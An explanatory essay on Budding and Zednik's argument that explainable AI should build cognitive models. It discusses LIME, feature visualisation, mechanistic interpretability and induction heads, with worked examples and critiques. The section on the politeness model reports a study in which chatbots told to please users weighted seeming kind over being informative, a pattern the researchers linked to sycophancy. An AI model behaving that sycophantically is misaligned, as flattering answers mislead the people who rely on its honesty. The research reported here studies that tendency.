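# Céline Budding and Carlos Zednik on whether explainable AI needs cognitive models

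## Opaque AI systems and two ways of explaining them

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to show what an opaque AI system does, why it does it and how it works. In the conference paper *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (2024), the philosophers Céline Budding and Carlos Zednik argue that the established XAI methods mostly either predict a system's behaviour or support changes to its internals, but not both. They propose that the field build cognitive models, which describe underlying processes and which cognitive scientists use to explain people and animals. They suggest that two recent methods, mechanistic interpretability and causal abstraction analysis, already produce such models.

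The paper appeared in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 conference, held in Rotterdam from 24 to 27 July according to the society's *Program for the 46th Annual Meeting* (2024). Budding and Zednik were then both at Eindhoven University of Technology, Zednik as an assistant professor and Budding as a doctoral candidate whom he co-supervised. Budding had already presented their joint work at a talk in Belgrade in September 2023. In the abstract for that talk, *Toward Cognitive Models in Explainable AI*, Budding and Zednik (2023) name mechanistic interpretability as a possible "missing link" between XAI and cognitive science, but they don't mention causal abstraction. Two weeks later Zednik gave an online talk for Umeå University with the same title as the later paper. In the abstract, published in *#frAIday*, Zednik (2023) says more bluntly that explanations in XAI look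 deficient by the standards of cognitive science.

The project predates both talks. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) acknowledges a startup grant, "Cognitive models as surrogate models for explainable AI", from Eindhoven's AI institute. Eindhoven University of Technology's record dates the grant project from January 2021 to December 2026 and lists Zednik as manager and Budding as a member. According to the university's *Thinking Assistants*, the project aims to find out how far different kinds of cognitive model help people understand, predict and intervene on black-box systems such as deep neural networks.

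### Opacity and levels of explanation

A system is opaque to a person who does not know its workings well enough to explain its behaviour. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes this idea from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a system opaque to an agent at a particular time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Humphreys did not analyse that phrase, but Zednik suggests that an element can be a step in turning an input into an output, and that it is relevant when the agent can cite it to explain another step or the final output. Because opacity depends on what the agent knows, a loan-scoring program may be opaque to the applicant and the bank clerk in quite different ways, and less opaque to the engineer who maintains it.

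Machine learning tends to produce systems that are opaque even to their makers. Developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the data, but training sets the numerical weights. Developers can read every weight afterwards, but this helps little because the weights interact in nonlinear ways and the features that matter may be spread over many of them. Taylor and Taylor (2020) point out in *Artificial cognition* that some practical image classifiers have more parameters than a person could read in fifty years.

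Budding and Zednik give two examples of why this matters. A bank should not trust a credit-scoring system if it cannot predict that the system will treat women and men equally, and a car maker should not trust a vision module if it does not know how to intervene when the module misses cyclists.

What counts as an explanation also depends on the question. The standard way to classify explanations in cognitive science comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who distinguished three levels for understanding a machine that processes information. Marr uses the example of a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*.

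At the computational level, one explains what the register does and why. It adds, and addition has properties that hold however one writes the numbers. The order of the items makes no difference, and adding zero changes nothing. The register adds rather than, say, multiplies because addition fits the rules people find appropriate for a bill, such as the rule that buying nothing should cost nothing.

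The algorithmic level concerns how the register gets the result. It needs a way of representing numbers and a procedure for working on them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary or as XXXVII in Roman numerals, and the choice makes some operations easy and others hard. For decimal digits, *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, gives the procedure children learn, which is to add the least significant digits first and carry if the sum exceeds 9. To add 37 and 25, the register adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and 1 to get 6, which gives 62. A register that worked in binary would follow different steps but print the same total.

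A description at the implementational level covers the wires and transistors that carry out the steps. A mechanical register could run the same decimal procedure with toothed wheels. Knowing the answer at one level therefore leaves much open at the others, and a good deal of the later argument depends on this. Zednik applies the scheme to AI by matching the levels to questions about what a program does, why and how it does it, and where in the system it happens.

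### Top-down methods

A top-down method starts from a system's behaviour and builds a simpler model that reproduces it. Budding and Zednik compare this with cognitive psychology, where researchers have mostly been unable to observe the processes they study. Taylor and Taylor trace the tradition to at least 1868, when Franciscus Donders used people's response times to separate the stages of perceiving a stimulus and selecting a response. Taylor and Taylor want psychologists to run the same kind of experiment on neural networks, and they expect more from it than Budding and Zednik do, because they think well-designed experiments on inputs and outputs support causal conclusions about what goes on inside the network.

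The best-known top-down method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced to explain single predictions of any classifier. "Model-agnostic" means that the user needs no access to the classifier's insides, only the ability to feed it inputs and record its outputs. LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple imitation of the complex one, that needs to be accurate only near the input in question. If f is the original system, x the input and G a family of simple models, the explanation is the model g in G that minimises

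L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term, L, measures how poorly g approximates f in the neighbourhood of x, and πₓ defines that neighbourhood by giving nearby inputs more weight than distant ones. The second term, Ω, measures how complicated g is. It can be the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree.

In practice, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, deleting words at random from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs f on each copy and fits a linear model g to the results by least squares, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. L is the sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between f and g multiplied by the copy's weight. The user sees a short list of words or patches, each with a number.

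A small numerical case shows what such a fit captures. Let the "black box" compute f = x₁x₂, and suppose that someone wants to explain its output of 6 at the point (2, 3). (The inputs here are plain numbers and not words that are present or absent, but the principle is the same.) With samples spread evenly around the point, the best linear imitation is

g = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6

At (2.1, 3.1) the surrogate gives 6.5 and the true value is 6.51. At (4, 5) it gives 16 and the true value is 20. The gap is always (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3), so it grows quickly once both inputs move away from the starting point. This barely affects the fit because distant samples get little weight. With LIME's exponential weighting and a width of 1, a sample at (2.1, 3.1) has a weight of about 0.98 and one at (4, 5) about 0.0003. Dropping x₂ makes the surrogate simpler but less accurate near the starting point. It leaves g = 3x₁,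 which gives 6.3 at (2.1, 3.1), an error of 0.21 instead of 0.01.

The surrogate g is a useful local description. It shows that near (2, 3) a small increase in x₁ raises the output by three times that increase, and that x₂ matters somewhat less. But it contains no information about how the box computes f. The box might multiply directly, add x₂ to itself x₁ times when x₁ is a whole number, look the answer up in a table, or add logarithms and convert back. LIME gives the same surrogate wherever these procedures give the same outputs, so g doesn't identify the box's algorithm in Marr's sense.

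LIME is still useful for its original purpose, deciding whether to trust a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME, a purely behavioural method, thus exposed a flaw in the dataset that was not apparent from the accuracy figure.

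Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledged that a faithful local explanation need not hold globally, and that where f bends sharply even close to x, there may be no linear model that fits. They thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling step as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

Other top-down methods imitate a system over all its inputs at once. The usual surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow by hand. Budding and Zednik cite a 2018 conference paper for "tree-extraction methods", which train a tree on a system's inputs and outputs. The citation does not quite fit, because the paper's preprint, *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), proposes changing the network itself. During training, the method fits a tree to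 the network's current predictions, counts the average number of tests the tree needs per prediction, and penalises the network when that number is high, so that a small tree can mimic the resulting network. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) say they train networks "to resemble" compact trees. For trees fitted to a finished network, Wu and colleagues cite work by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik from 1996.

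The slip doesn't undermine the category, since Craven and Shavlik's method fits Budding and Zednik's description. But it blurs the distinction Zednik drew in 2019 between explaining an opaque system after the fact and building a less opaque one. Budding and Zednik also write that a tree can approximate a system's global behaviour "to an arbitrary degree of precision". Across the twelve prediction tasks that Wu and colleagues report, mostly medical ones, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, even though the networks had been trained to be easy to imitate. A larger tree could presumably come closer, but it would be harder to follow.

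### Bottom-up methods

Bottom-up methods start from the parts of the system. They follow the example of neuroscience, where researchers record from single cells and look for the stimuli that excite them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) make this comparison in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and note that with an artificial network, researchers can synthesise a unit's preferred stimulus instead of searching for it.

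Budding and Zednik's example is the technique that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The researcher picks one unit in the network and starts from an image of random noise. Using calculus, the researcher finds how to change each pixel to make the unit more active, nudges all the pixels accordingly, and repeats the step, 2,560 times for most of the published pictures. The final image shows what activates the unit most, and the researcher uses it to identify what the unit detects. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short companion post, reports that early layers detect edges, while later ones detect textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

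On its own, the procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but doesn't resemble anything. Olah and colleagues suppress the noise by slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image between steps, which keeps only the patterns that still activate the unit after these changes.

The resulting pictures also need careful interpretation. The picture for one unit looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When Olah and colleagues generated several pictures that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. A real photograph of a spoon with the right colour and grain also activated it. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which suggested to them that single units may not be the right pieces to interpret. They concluded that feature visualisation would never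 give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself.

These are the field's earlier tools. Budding and Zednik call such methods "traditional" in some places and the "current state-of-the-art" in others, but LIME was already eight years old and feature visualisation nearly seven when their paper came out. "Traditional" is the better label, especially in 2026. Mechanistic interpretability grew partly out of feature visualisation.

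Marr had already seen the weakness of the approach when it was applied to brains. In the early 1970s, neurophysiologists found cells in the visual system that fired at the sight of a hand. Marr objected that they had shown that such cells exist, but not why or how the cells come to respond as they do, and that the discovery "certainly did not allow us to program one".

A further limitation of feature visualisation is that it shows what activates a unit but not how the unit affects the output. Suppose that a network has one unit, e, that responds to pointy ears and another, p, that responds to slit pupils (the two features are Budding's), and that its score for "cat" is 0 × e + 5 × p. Both units are nearly always active in photographs of cats, so e is an excellent predictor of the answer "cat", and feature visualisation would produce a good picture of pointy ears for it. But when both units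 have the value 1, the score is 5, and it stays at 5 if e is switched off. If p is switched off instead, the score falls to 0. Only switching units off reveals which one the answer depends on, and feature visualisation does not include this step.

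## Cognitive models and the argument for using them on AI

Budding and Zednik use "cognitive model" to mean a scientist's mathematical or computational description of the process that produces a behaviour. Such a model belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, and they liken the process to software and the brain to the hardware that runs it. They warn that the term can also mean a person's internal picture of the world, often called a mental model.

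Budding and Zednik describe good cognitive models as "dually constrained". A model has to reproduce the system's behaviour, and its steps have to correspond to causal processes in the hardware. LIME's surrogate models are constrained only by behaviour, and feature visualisations only by the system's internals.

### Two ways of building a cognitive model

Budding and Zednik admit that building cognitive models remains something of a "dark art", a phrase from a 2016 paper by Zednik and Frank Jäkel. They describe two common strategies.

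The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer named one of them "tools-to-theories". The researcher takes an algorithm that already works in engineering or statistics, supposes that the mind solves a similar task in the same way, and looks for traces of the algorithm in the nervous system. One of Budding and Zednik's examples is the drift-diffusion model of decision-making. Suppose that a person watches a cloud of flickering dots and has to say whether it is drifting left or right. In the model, a running total starts at zero. The display pushes the total towards the correct answer at an average rate v, and random noise jostles it on the way. The person answers when the total reaches a bound, a for one answer and −a for the other. With noise of unit strength, the model gives

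probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−2va))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

If v is 0.5 and a is 1, the person is right 73% of the time and takes 0.92 time units on average. A more cautious person with a bound of 2 is right 88% of the time but takes 3.05 units. Psychologists can compare both figures with real answers and response times, which is the constraint from above. For the constraint from below, they need signs of a running total in the brain. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, cite work by Joshua Gold and Michael Shadlen on populations of neurons whose activity tracks the accumulation of evidence. Many other procedures could turn noisy evidence into a choice, and Zednik and Jäkel say the strategy is valuable because it narrows down which ones to try.

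The other strategy is functional analysis, which the philosopher Robert Cummins described in the 1980s. The researcher splits a complex capacity into simpler ones, then splits those again. Budding and Zednik's example is language learning, which one might divide into learning grammatical rules and learning how meanings relate. The analysis is complete when each capacity is simple enough to identify with the behaviour of particular parts of the system, such as neurons or columns of brain tissue. Until then, only the behaviour of the whole system constrains the analysis, and a researcher could divide language learning in many other ways.

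### The argument

Set out in steps, Budding and Zednik's argument runs as follows:

1. To trust an AI system, people must be able both to predict its behaviour and to control it by intervening on the system.
2. Established XAI methods give people at most one of these abilities.
3. Cognitive models give people both, because they are dually constrained.
4. XAI should therefore build cognitive models of AI systems.

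For the premise about trust, Budding and Zednik draw on the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, which they read as requiring that humans can accurately describe and control what AI systems do.

The stated strength of the conclusion varies. The paper's title asks whether XAI "needs" cognitive models. In the abstract for Zednik's 2023 talk, they "are needed" if XAI is to promote fairness, robustness and high performance. In the paper's abstract, XAI "should" follow cognitive science, and in its conclusion, XAI "could benefit" from doing so. The last wording fits the premises best. They imply that cognitive models would suffice, but "need" requires the further premise that nothing else would, which Budding and Zednik don't argue for.

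### Who needs to predict and who needs to control

Zednik's earlier work gives reason to doubt that everyone who deals with an AI system needs both abilities. In a framework he proposed in 2019, he borrows a list of six roles from Richard Tomsett and colleagues and matches each role to the questions its holder is likely to ask. His running example is a program that scores loan applicants for risk.

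| Role | In the loan example | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller who enters the applicant's details | What does the system do? |
| Executor | Back-office employee who decides on the loan | Why does it do it? |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why does it do it? |
| Data-subject | Earlier borrower whose records trained the system | Why does it do it? |
| Examiner | Regulator checking for discrimination | Why does it do it? |
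| Creator | Engineer who builds and maintains the system | How does it do it, and where? |

The teller has to know the format for a date of birth, and the back-office employee has to know that a score of 0.794 means high risk. The "why" questions concern the world outside the system, for instance whether the program has linked foreign birthplaces with bad debts. Zednik stresses that answering them doesn't require looking inside the system, and that only the creator's questions do. He mentions cognitive models under "how" questions, as the usual answer in cognitive science, so in his framework they mainly serve engineers.

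Budding and Zednik's two opening examples support the same conclusion, because the bank has to predict and the car maker has to intervene, but neither has to do both. This is an inference, not a published criticism.

We can keep most of the premise by assuming a division of labour. Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that laypeople often trust a technology because they believe someone understands it deeply. So perhaps the teller and the applicant need neither ability as long as some expert has both. That weaker premise is plausible and is enough for the argument.

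It is harder to say whether control has to involve the system's internals. The car maker could add thousands of pictures of cyclists to the training data, retrain the module and test it again, without learning how it recognises a cyclist. (This objection, too, is an inference.) Zednik considers changing a system's behaviour through its inputs, and replies that changes to its intermediate states are likely to be "far more wide-ranging and systematic". That seems right for inputs, but retraining also changes the intermediate states, even if the car maker doesn't know what they do. Kästner and Crook appeal to the EU's AI Act, which requires that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to intervene in their operation. However, the same article of the Act mentions a stop button, which an overseer could press without a cognitive model.

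### Methods that came close before 2024

The premise that established methods give at most one ability is a generalisation, which Budding and Zednik hedge with words such as "typically" and "rarely". Two 2018 studies that Zednik discusses in his framework show how much these hedges matter.

David Bau and colleagues studied networks that generate realistic pictures of scenes such as churches. They found units whose activity correlated with the presence of trees. Switching those units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, with no loss of image quality. This bottom-up method gives researchers control, but only over the features whose units they have found.

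Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues came closer to a cognitive model. They trained networks to work out nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time, and asked which of two procedures the networks followed. A recursive procedure finishes each bracket before using it, so after reading the 3 it should hold 2 − 3 = −1. A cumulative procedure keeps a running answer and flips the signs as the brackets require, so after reading the 3 it should have computed 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6. Both procedures end at −1, so the final answer doesn't show which one a network used. Hupkes and colleagues therefore trained small secondary networks, called diagnostic classifiers, to predict a number from the main network's internal activity after each symbol. The predictions fitted the cumulative procedure better.

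This explicit algorithm yields the right answers, and researchers checked it against the network's internals six years before Budding and Zednik's paper. Only an intervention is missing, and Zednik notes that it is unclear how one could use a diagnostic classifier to change what the network does. Even so, established methods were closer to cognitive models than the contrast between top-down and bottom-up suggests.

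### What the dual constraint can deliver

The argument depends mostly on the claim that cognitive models give people both abilities. That claim faces a problem familiar from cognitive science, which is that different processes can produce the same behaviour, as the two procedures for nested sums do. Evidence from inside the system rules out some of these processes but may leave more than one. Researchers test a model on a limited set of inputs and interventions, and two models that match on all of these may still differ on the next one. This is a practical problem for neural networks, since there are now formal and experimental results on how many different explanations can fit the same network.

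Budding and Zednik also concede that a cognitive model need not be interpretable, that is, small, simple and made of parts that mean something to a person. They write that many of the best cognitive models are not interpretable and that some are themselves neural networks. They consider interpretability a practical advantage when building and using a model. Zednik had already argued that cognitive scientists increasingly do without models whose parts stand for recognisable things, and that XAI might do the same.

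The concession costs more than they allow. Consider an exact copy of the network one wants to explain. It reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and its causal structure matches the original's part for part, so it meets both constraints, yet it explains nothing. Budding and Zednik can answer that a cognitive model has to be abstract and a copy is not. But a model with half as many parameters would be more abstract and hardly more useful. Some demand for simplicity seems to be doing work in the argument alongside the dual constraint. (The objection is an inference from their definitions.)

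Another inferred gap is between intervening on a model and intervening on the system it describes. Budding and Zednik say that cognitive models support interventions because researchers can modify a component or a parameter. Anyone can raise the bound in the drift-diffusion model from 1 to 2, but making a person more cautious by acting on the brain requires knowing which cells set the bound. Researchers can use a cognitive model to control a system only to the extent that they have located the model's parts in that system.

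Budding and Zednik anticipate the objection that artificial intelligence may be nothing like human intelligence. They reply that the method can carry over even if the processes differ, because cognitive science and XAI both try to explain complicated nonlinear systems that learn from changing environments and adapt to them. Kästner and Crook add a reason for optimism when they answer the complaint that nobody fully understands the brain either. They point out that developers know a network's architecture, training data and every weight, and can run any experiment on it with complete precision. Budding and Zednik's reply works well for functional analysis, which starts from the system at hand. The objection is a bigger problem for tools-to-theories, since a researcher who borrows a ready-made theory of human thought also borrows its assumptions about what people want and how they reason.

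### Neighbouring positions

Kästner and Crook reach a similar diagnosis with a different argument. They object to the "divide-and-conquer" strategy in XAI, their term for picking a separate method for each context in which someone wants an explanation. (Budding and Zednik use the same phrase for functional analysis, which Kästner and Crook recommend.) They want researchers to uncover how the parts of a trained system work together as a whole, as biologists do with organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers could explain it once they found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

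Their main case is the work of Chris Olah's team on GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. The team sorted the units in the early layers into families and traced the connections into the units that detect curves. The team described the result in a few sentences, saying that simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines into curves. One member then followed that description to set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the trained one did. This was a demanding test because the circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but it covered only one circuit in the first five layers, a small part of the system.

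Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the work takes time, money and rare skills, and may be worth it only where the stakes are high. They don't expect it to predict exactly how a system will behave in a particular social setting, and they want to keep methods such as LIME for narrower questions.

Ku and colleagues are more open to purely behavioural evidence. They propose studying language models at all three of Marr's levels, using cognitive scientists' methods for each. A computational-level analysis, for example, starts from the fact that developers train language models to predict the next piece of text. Researchers can predict from this, without examining a model's internals, that it should do better when the right answer is a common string, even in tasks where that ought to make no difference. Thomas McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. When they asked it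 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues infer a model's processes from its patterns of error, as psychologists do with people. Models that process images can easily spot an object with a unique feature, but they get worse at finding one defined by a combination of features as the number of other objects grows. People show a similar pattern, and Ku and colleagues take the models' pattern as a sign that they process many objects at once and mix up their features. The inference is indirect, but often no better one is available, because many leading companies keep their models' weights private and outsiders can study only the models' behaviour. For those systems, only the developer can meet Budding and Zednik's lower constraint.

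Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, address researchers who look inside neural networks and tend to treat behavioural work as second-best. They argue that behaviour shows what needs explaining, and that unusual errors help to distinguish between possible mechanisms. They cite Budding and Zednik in support of extending this use of behavioural evidence from cognitive science to AI.

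They also deny that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features, get more or fewer features depending on the settings they choose. Many treat this as a defect, but Williams and colleagues compare it with biology, where one scientist studies organs and another cells, and neither has the "true" parts of the body. A breakdown is good if it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene for the purpose at hand.

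This makes underdetermination less of a problem. If two models of a network divide it differently but both predict well and guide interventions, an engineer can use whichever is more convenient. It does not help when the models predict different results from the same intervention, because at least one of them is wrong.

### A model of politeness fitted to chatbots

Few researchers have taken an explicit model from cognitive science and fitted it to a language model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues did this with a model of polite speech in their 2025 paper *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (earlier titled "Inside you are many wolves"). The psychologist Erica Yoon and colleagues built that model in 2020 to explain how people choose their words when honesty and kindness conflict.

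In the experiment, someone has baked a cake, say, and asks what the speaker thought of it. The speaker's true opinion is between one and five stars. There are eight possible answers, four descriptions such as "amazing" and their negations. According to the model, the speaker chooses an answer u, given a true opinion s, with a probability proportional to

exp(α × [ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre])

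U_inf measures how well the answer conveys the true opinion, as the logarithm of the probability that a listener who hears u will infer s. U_soc measures kindness, as the number of stars the listener will expect on hearing u. U_pre is high when the answer makes the speaker seem to strike a certain balance between being informative and being kind, represented by a number φ between 0 (all kindness) and 1 (all information). The three ω values are the weights the speaker gives to these aims, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

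A simplified example with invented numbers, leaving out appearances, shows how the weights affect the speaker's choice of words. The cake deserves one star. On hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.8 and expects 1.2 stars on average. On hearing "not amazing", the listener gives one star a probability of 0.3 and expects 2.5 stars on average. With weights of 0.8 for information and 0.2 for kindness, "terrible" scores 0.06 and "not amazing" scores −0.46, so the speaker prefers "terrible". With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the scores are 0.63 and 1.02, so the speaker prefers "not amazing". Yoon and colleagues found that people who want to be both honest and kind favour such indirect answers when their opinion is low.

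Murthy and colleagues gave the same kind of scenario to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. They varied how much the models reasoned before answering (not at all, a little or a moderate amount) and the instructions, which were to be informative, to make the person feel good, or to do both. They estimated φ, α and the weights from the answers. Without special instructions, φ was 0.23 higher with a little reasoning than with none, and 0.21 higher with a moderate amount, so the models leaned further towards appearing informative. Instructions shifted the estimates in the expected directions, but more sharply than in people, for whom φ was 0.49 when they aimed to inform and 0.37 when they aimed to be kind. Models told to make someone feel good put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on actually being informative or kind, a pattern Murthy and colleagues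 had linked in advance to sycophancy.

They then tracked two smaller open models through further training, using two feedback datasets and two training algorithms, for eight combinations in all. The estimates changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the algorithm.

The study meets the upper half of the dual constraint. The fitted parameters predicted held-out answers with a mean squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. This is a modest test, because it doesn't show that the model predicts better than a rival account of the same answers. The study doesn't meet the lower half. Murthy and colleagues changed prompts and training, but they did not look for the cognitive model's weights inside any network, and with the commercial models they could not have done so. A developer who wanted a less sycophantic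 chatbot would learn from the cognitive model which weight to change, but not where in the network to change it. Murthy and colleagues also acknowledge that the goals built into a theory of human politeness may not be the ones that best describe a language model.

### Representations in Budding's dissertation

To find such a weight inside a network, researchers need a standard for saying that a pattern of activity represents it. In her dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, completed in November 2025, Budding defends a "cognitivist" approach to language models, which explains what they write by positing internal states and processes such as mental representations. Because a researcher can call almost any pattern a representation, she adopts a criterion from the philosopher Rosa Cao.

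In the workshop slides *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) asks why anyone needs representations if a purely physical description of the brain is possible. One answer Cao considers is that representations could connect facts about wiring with facts about behaviour, the two things a dually constrained model has to bring together. On Cao's account, a pattern of activity counts as a representation if researchers have a probe that can repeatedly identify it, and if manipulating it has effects that fit the role they have assigned to it. The pointy-ears unit in the earlier cat classifier would not count, because researchers can find it reliably but gain nothing by manipulating it.

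Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, class this view as pragmatist about both the physical patterns that represent and what they represent. The drawback is that what counts as a representation depends partly on the researcher's probe and purpose. That may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to predict and control a system.

Budding gives an example of such a test in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview with Cursor, Eindhoven's university news outlet. Suppose researchers alter a language model so that it places Paris in Italy, then ask it where the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower are. If the model now places those in Italy too, the change has affected internal structure that its answers about Paris share. If only the answer about Paris changes, the model may be handling each question separately. Budding follows the philosopher Martin Davies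 in calling this kind of shared structure "tacit knowledge". It affects behaviour, but the system does not store it as an explicit rule. After assessing two published methods that intervene on language models, she finds promising but preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge.

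## Mechanistic interpretability and the example of induction heads

Mechanistic interpretability is research that identifies the internal parts and operations by which a trained network produces a behaviour. Budding and Zednik count it as functional analysis, the strategy of splitting a capacity into simpler ones. In their example, a language model's basic task is to predict the next word, and one capacity that helps is in-context learning, in which the model uses earlier text or examples in the prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. Budding and Zednik say that researchers have located this capacity in components called induction heads.

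This approach starts from a network's behaviour, so it requires little prior knowledge of the internals. But it assumes that the network's processing divides into parts with separate functions. Induction heads are a favourable case for that assumption, because in very small models researchers can trace them to individual weights.

### How an induction head works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, most layers contain both multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position in the text separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions.

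For the current token, an attention head computes a score for each position so far and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. It then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed that one set of the model's parameters determines where a head gets its information and another determines what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

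In a single-layer model, a head can only compare the current token with each earlier token. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

A second layer allows a more powerful procedure. Suppose a text contains token 812 followed by token 45, and 812 now appears again.

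1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The position of token 45 now carries the mark "preceded by 812".
2. At the second 812, the induction head gives a high score to any position whose mark matches the current token. The position of token 45 matches.
3. The induction head copies 45 from that position, which raises the probability that the model will predict 45 next.

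The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It takes two layers because the second step uses the first step's output.

Random tokens provide a clean test because knowledge of language doesn't help predict them. Suppose researchers draw 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and show the model the sequence twice. They measure prediction error as loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. On the first pass, the model can do no better than p = 1/50,000, which gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). On the second pass, the first token is still unpredictable because nothing signals that the sequence is starting again, but the model can copy the other 49, so the loss on each can fall towards zero. Perfect copying would bring the average loss for the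 second pass down to about 0.2 nats.

When Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a random sequence repeated three times, its induction heads attended to the tokens that the theory predicts. The weights of these heads also had the matching and copying structure that the theory requires. Elhage and colleagues therefore had an explicit algorithm that fitted both the behaviour and the internals of this small model.

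Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, mention signs of a second algorithm in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In this algorithm, an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence, and the induction head attends to the position after it. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, so we can't tell which algorithm a model uses just from knowing that it has induction heads.

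### Which experiments support the link

According to Budding and Zednik, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a toy model, showed that they occur throughout "the original LLM", and verified, partly by "knocking out" the heads, that they are responsible for in-context learning there. The 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues does not contain this evidence. It covers models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and leaves larger models to a later paper. It does report an ablation, in which researchers disable part of a network and observe what changes, but this tested the combined effect of heads that pass information through one another. Olsson and colleagues report knocking out induction heads in their 2022 paper, which Budding and Zednik don't cite.

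Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and measured in-context learning as the difference in average loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. (A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither the heads nor much in-context learning.

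A coincidence in timing could have another cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to let a head use the preceding token directly. With this change, one-layer models also developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

They ran the knock-outs only on small models, with one to six layers. In those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. One obstacle was cost. A larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes longer, so by their estimate a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs about ten thousand times as much computation. They rated their evidence as follows:

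| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLPs | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLPs | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

Budding and Zednik's summary therefore overstates the evidence by applying a causal result from small models to a large one. For large models, Olsson and colleagues offered mainly correlations, and they called that case "preliminary and indirect". The phrase "the original LLM" is also misleading, because the toy models were not reduced versions of a larger model.

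In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random sequences but also performed more abstract tasks. One helped translate between English, French and German. Another handled lines such as "January bird" and "grey bird", each followed by a number for its type. At "January bird" it attended mainly to the earlier "April fish", which has the same pattern of month and animal, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. Across similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. These cases make a wider role for induction heads plausible, but Olsson and colleagues present them as anecdotes.

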